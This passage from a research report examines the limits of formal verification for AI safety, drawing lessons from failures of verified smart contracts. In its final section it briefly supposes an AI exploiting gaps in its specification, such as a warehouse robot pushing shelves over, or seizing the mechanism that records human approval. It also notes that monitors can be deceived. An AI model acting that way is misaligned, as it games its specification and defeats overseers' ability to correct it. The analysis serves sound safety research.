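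*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the argument about the world model in detail. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to get data on the starting conditions accurate enough for strong guarantees. Engineers have understood such limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI mostly dismiss them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

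*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection by the AI researcher Goertzel, that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. This is less worrying, because a new theory of physics would still have to agree with the old one about how warehouse robots brake. A bigger risk for contracts is a change in the rules they run under, such as Ethereum's 2025 change to ordinary accounts.

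The safety specification is a greater difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Stating this formally requires definitions of both harm and causation. Researchers have proposed some, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither term is easy to formalize in general. People also disagree about how much risk to accept, whereas depositors in an exchange at least agree that they want their money back. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally settle the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation, and ARIA has funded research into how groups could do this.

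The properties missing from the Balancer and Dexter specifications were simple enough to state in one sentence each. People left them out because they had little time, thought the danger was small or did not think of it. The contract record therefore shows that an exact model of the machine does not prevent serious omissions, but it is not evidence of how well a large and patient effort to specify harm would do.

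### Testing the replies

In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, arguing that AI is likely to bring both much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically sophisticated systems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) is a longer reply to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others. The record of verified contracts supports some of the arguments in these replies better than others.

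One argument is that proofs can begin with narrow tasks. Ammann's thesis gives the examples of balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain and designing clinical trials. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could formally verify the results. The commenter also doubted that anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Hatfield-Dodds favors using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work, partly because a developer who built only such tools could not compete with general-purpose AI.

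Smart contracts are about as narrow as useful programs get, and the ones in these cases still failed. The damage depended on how much relied on each contract, which is why the same kind of token cost Lendf.Me far more than Uniswap V1. Similarly, an error in an AI that only forecasts electricity demand could black out a country if every power station follows its forecasts. Supporters should therefore examine what relies on the AI as carefully as what it does.

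Another reply concerns what a guarantee has to promise. Dickson wrote that advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's program, called this unfair. The approach aims at a quantifiable bound on the risk, which need not be zero. This is right as a reading of Dalrymple and colleagues, but the bound still holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Let q be the probability that one of these is wrong in a way that matters. Then the most that the certificate supports is

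probability of harm ≤ δ + q

Suppose the certificate puts the risk, δ, at one in a million, and careful reviewers think the chance of a serious mistake in the model or the specification, q, is 1%. The total risk is then about 1%, and reducing δ to zero would hardly change it. Balancer's solvency proofs had a δ of zero, and the loss came entirely from a mistake in the model or the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to include some of q in the proof. They would use many possible world models at once and allow for Knightian uncertainty, which can't be expressed as a probability. They also recommend over-approximation, meaning a model that allows more than can really happen. Over-approximation has worked for contracts in Bräm and colleagues' treatment of outside calls and in CertiK's repaired proof.

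Over-approximation is harder in the physical world. An exchange can stay safe whatever the token does by locking its own functions. But if a world model allowed people to do anything at any speed, no moving robot would satisfy the specification. The modeler therefore has to rule out some behavior, and may rule out something people actually do. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". That is too strong as a general statement, since contract verifiers already use them, but nobody has shown how to construct one for human behavior.

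Probabilities also rest on assumptions that the figures don't show. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards each fail once in n cases, and fail independently, they fail together once in n² cases. If n is 1,000, that is once in a million cases. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often. For KelpDAO's bridge, the shared cause would have been a common source of data.

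When a safety guarantee depends on a condition, monitoring can check whether that condition holds. For example, a proof that a robot is safe if nobody runs gives its owner a reason to install a sensor that detects runners. The commenter who dismissed over-approximation approved of monitoring an AI while it operates, but mistakenly thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Ammann's thesis includes monitoring that checks whether new observations fit the mathematical model. But attackers can deceive monitoring tools too, as they did in the KelpDAO theft.

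Supporters also argue that people can review and improve specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Good evidence suggests that such review works. Mutation testing led Diem's developers to fix 13 gaps, and Nielsen and colleagues found contradictions in the specification of Dexter 2. But review often stops once a system is running. A similar rounding flaw remained in Balancer's other pools for more than two years after the 2023 theft. ARIA's eight-week cycles include regular review, but only until the program ends.

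The contract record best supports the reply that partial guarantees remove whole classes of failure. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, contrasts this with finding and patching bugs one at a time, which helps attackers and defenders about equally. The main precedent is HACMS, a project run by the US defense research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017. It produced verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Evidence from the failures also supports this reply. Nobody created counterfeit pool tokens at Balancer, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols.

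Dexter's specification covered every function and the code stayed within it, but the specification itself had a flaw that an attacker could exploit. ARIA's call for proposals therefore goes too far when it says that if people can specify a system's possible behaviors and prove that it stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". The call corrects this a few pages later, when it explains why ARIA wants an independent team of attackers.

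Proofs about code also leave other kinds of attack possible. ARIA cites estimates that 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit the behavior of code and do not rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. If proofs eliminated all of these, 60% to 70% of the cost would remain, and criminals would probably put more effort into the other kinds. The KelpDAO theft began when attackers tricked a developer into running malicious software, a step that would not count as "pure cyber" under ARIA's definition. Attackers could trick an AI in the same way even if its software were perfectly verified.

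### Where the comparison breaks down

In some respects contracts make the problem look easier than it is. A contract does nothing until somebody calls it, so the people looking for gaps in its specification are outsiders. An AI that searches for effective plans can find gaps without outside help, and a powerful search would make even an obscure omission dangerous. The warehouse robot's specification only forbids touching people, so if the robot earns a higher score for faster deliveries, it may learn to clear its path by pushing shelves over. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, that an AI trained on human approval might take control of the mechanism that records it.

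Contract failures are also easier to study. Researchers can replay a theft exactly on a copy of the blockchain, which is impossible with an accident involving people. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, but a thief can still send the money back, as Euler's attacker did. A death or a lasting loss of human control over AI would have no equivalent remedy.

In other respects, smart contracts make proofs look worse than they would for AI systems. Anyone can read a contract's code, attack it anonymously and receive the money within seconds, whereas a hospital or factory can decide who gives instructions to its AI and can switch it off. This advantage is shrinking because, as Dalrymple points out, power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. Engineers of physical systems can also add safety margins. If a robot needs 3 meters to stop, its designers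 can have it brake when a person is 10 meters away, which also protects people who are running. Small errors also seldom accumulate in physical systems as they did in Balancer, where attackers repeated an error of less than one unit until it was worth millions.

The cases in this report are all failures. Nobody has counted the verified contracts that have held money safely for years, or those in which a proof prevented a theft by exposing a bug before launch. The cases therefore show how proofs go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, for contracts or for AI.

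The most important difference between smart contracts and AI may be the opportunity to learn from mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers could improve because each collapse was local and left wreckage to examine. Contract developers have had an even better opportunity, since every theft is on a public ledger and explanations are often available within hours, but they were still slow to apply some lessons. If a sufficiently powerful AI failed, there might be no second attempt. Anyone who plans to improve its specification through experience has to limit what the AI can do until they have enough experience.
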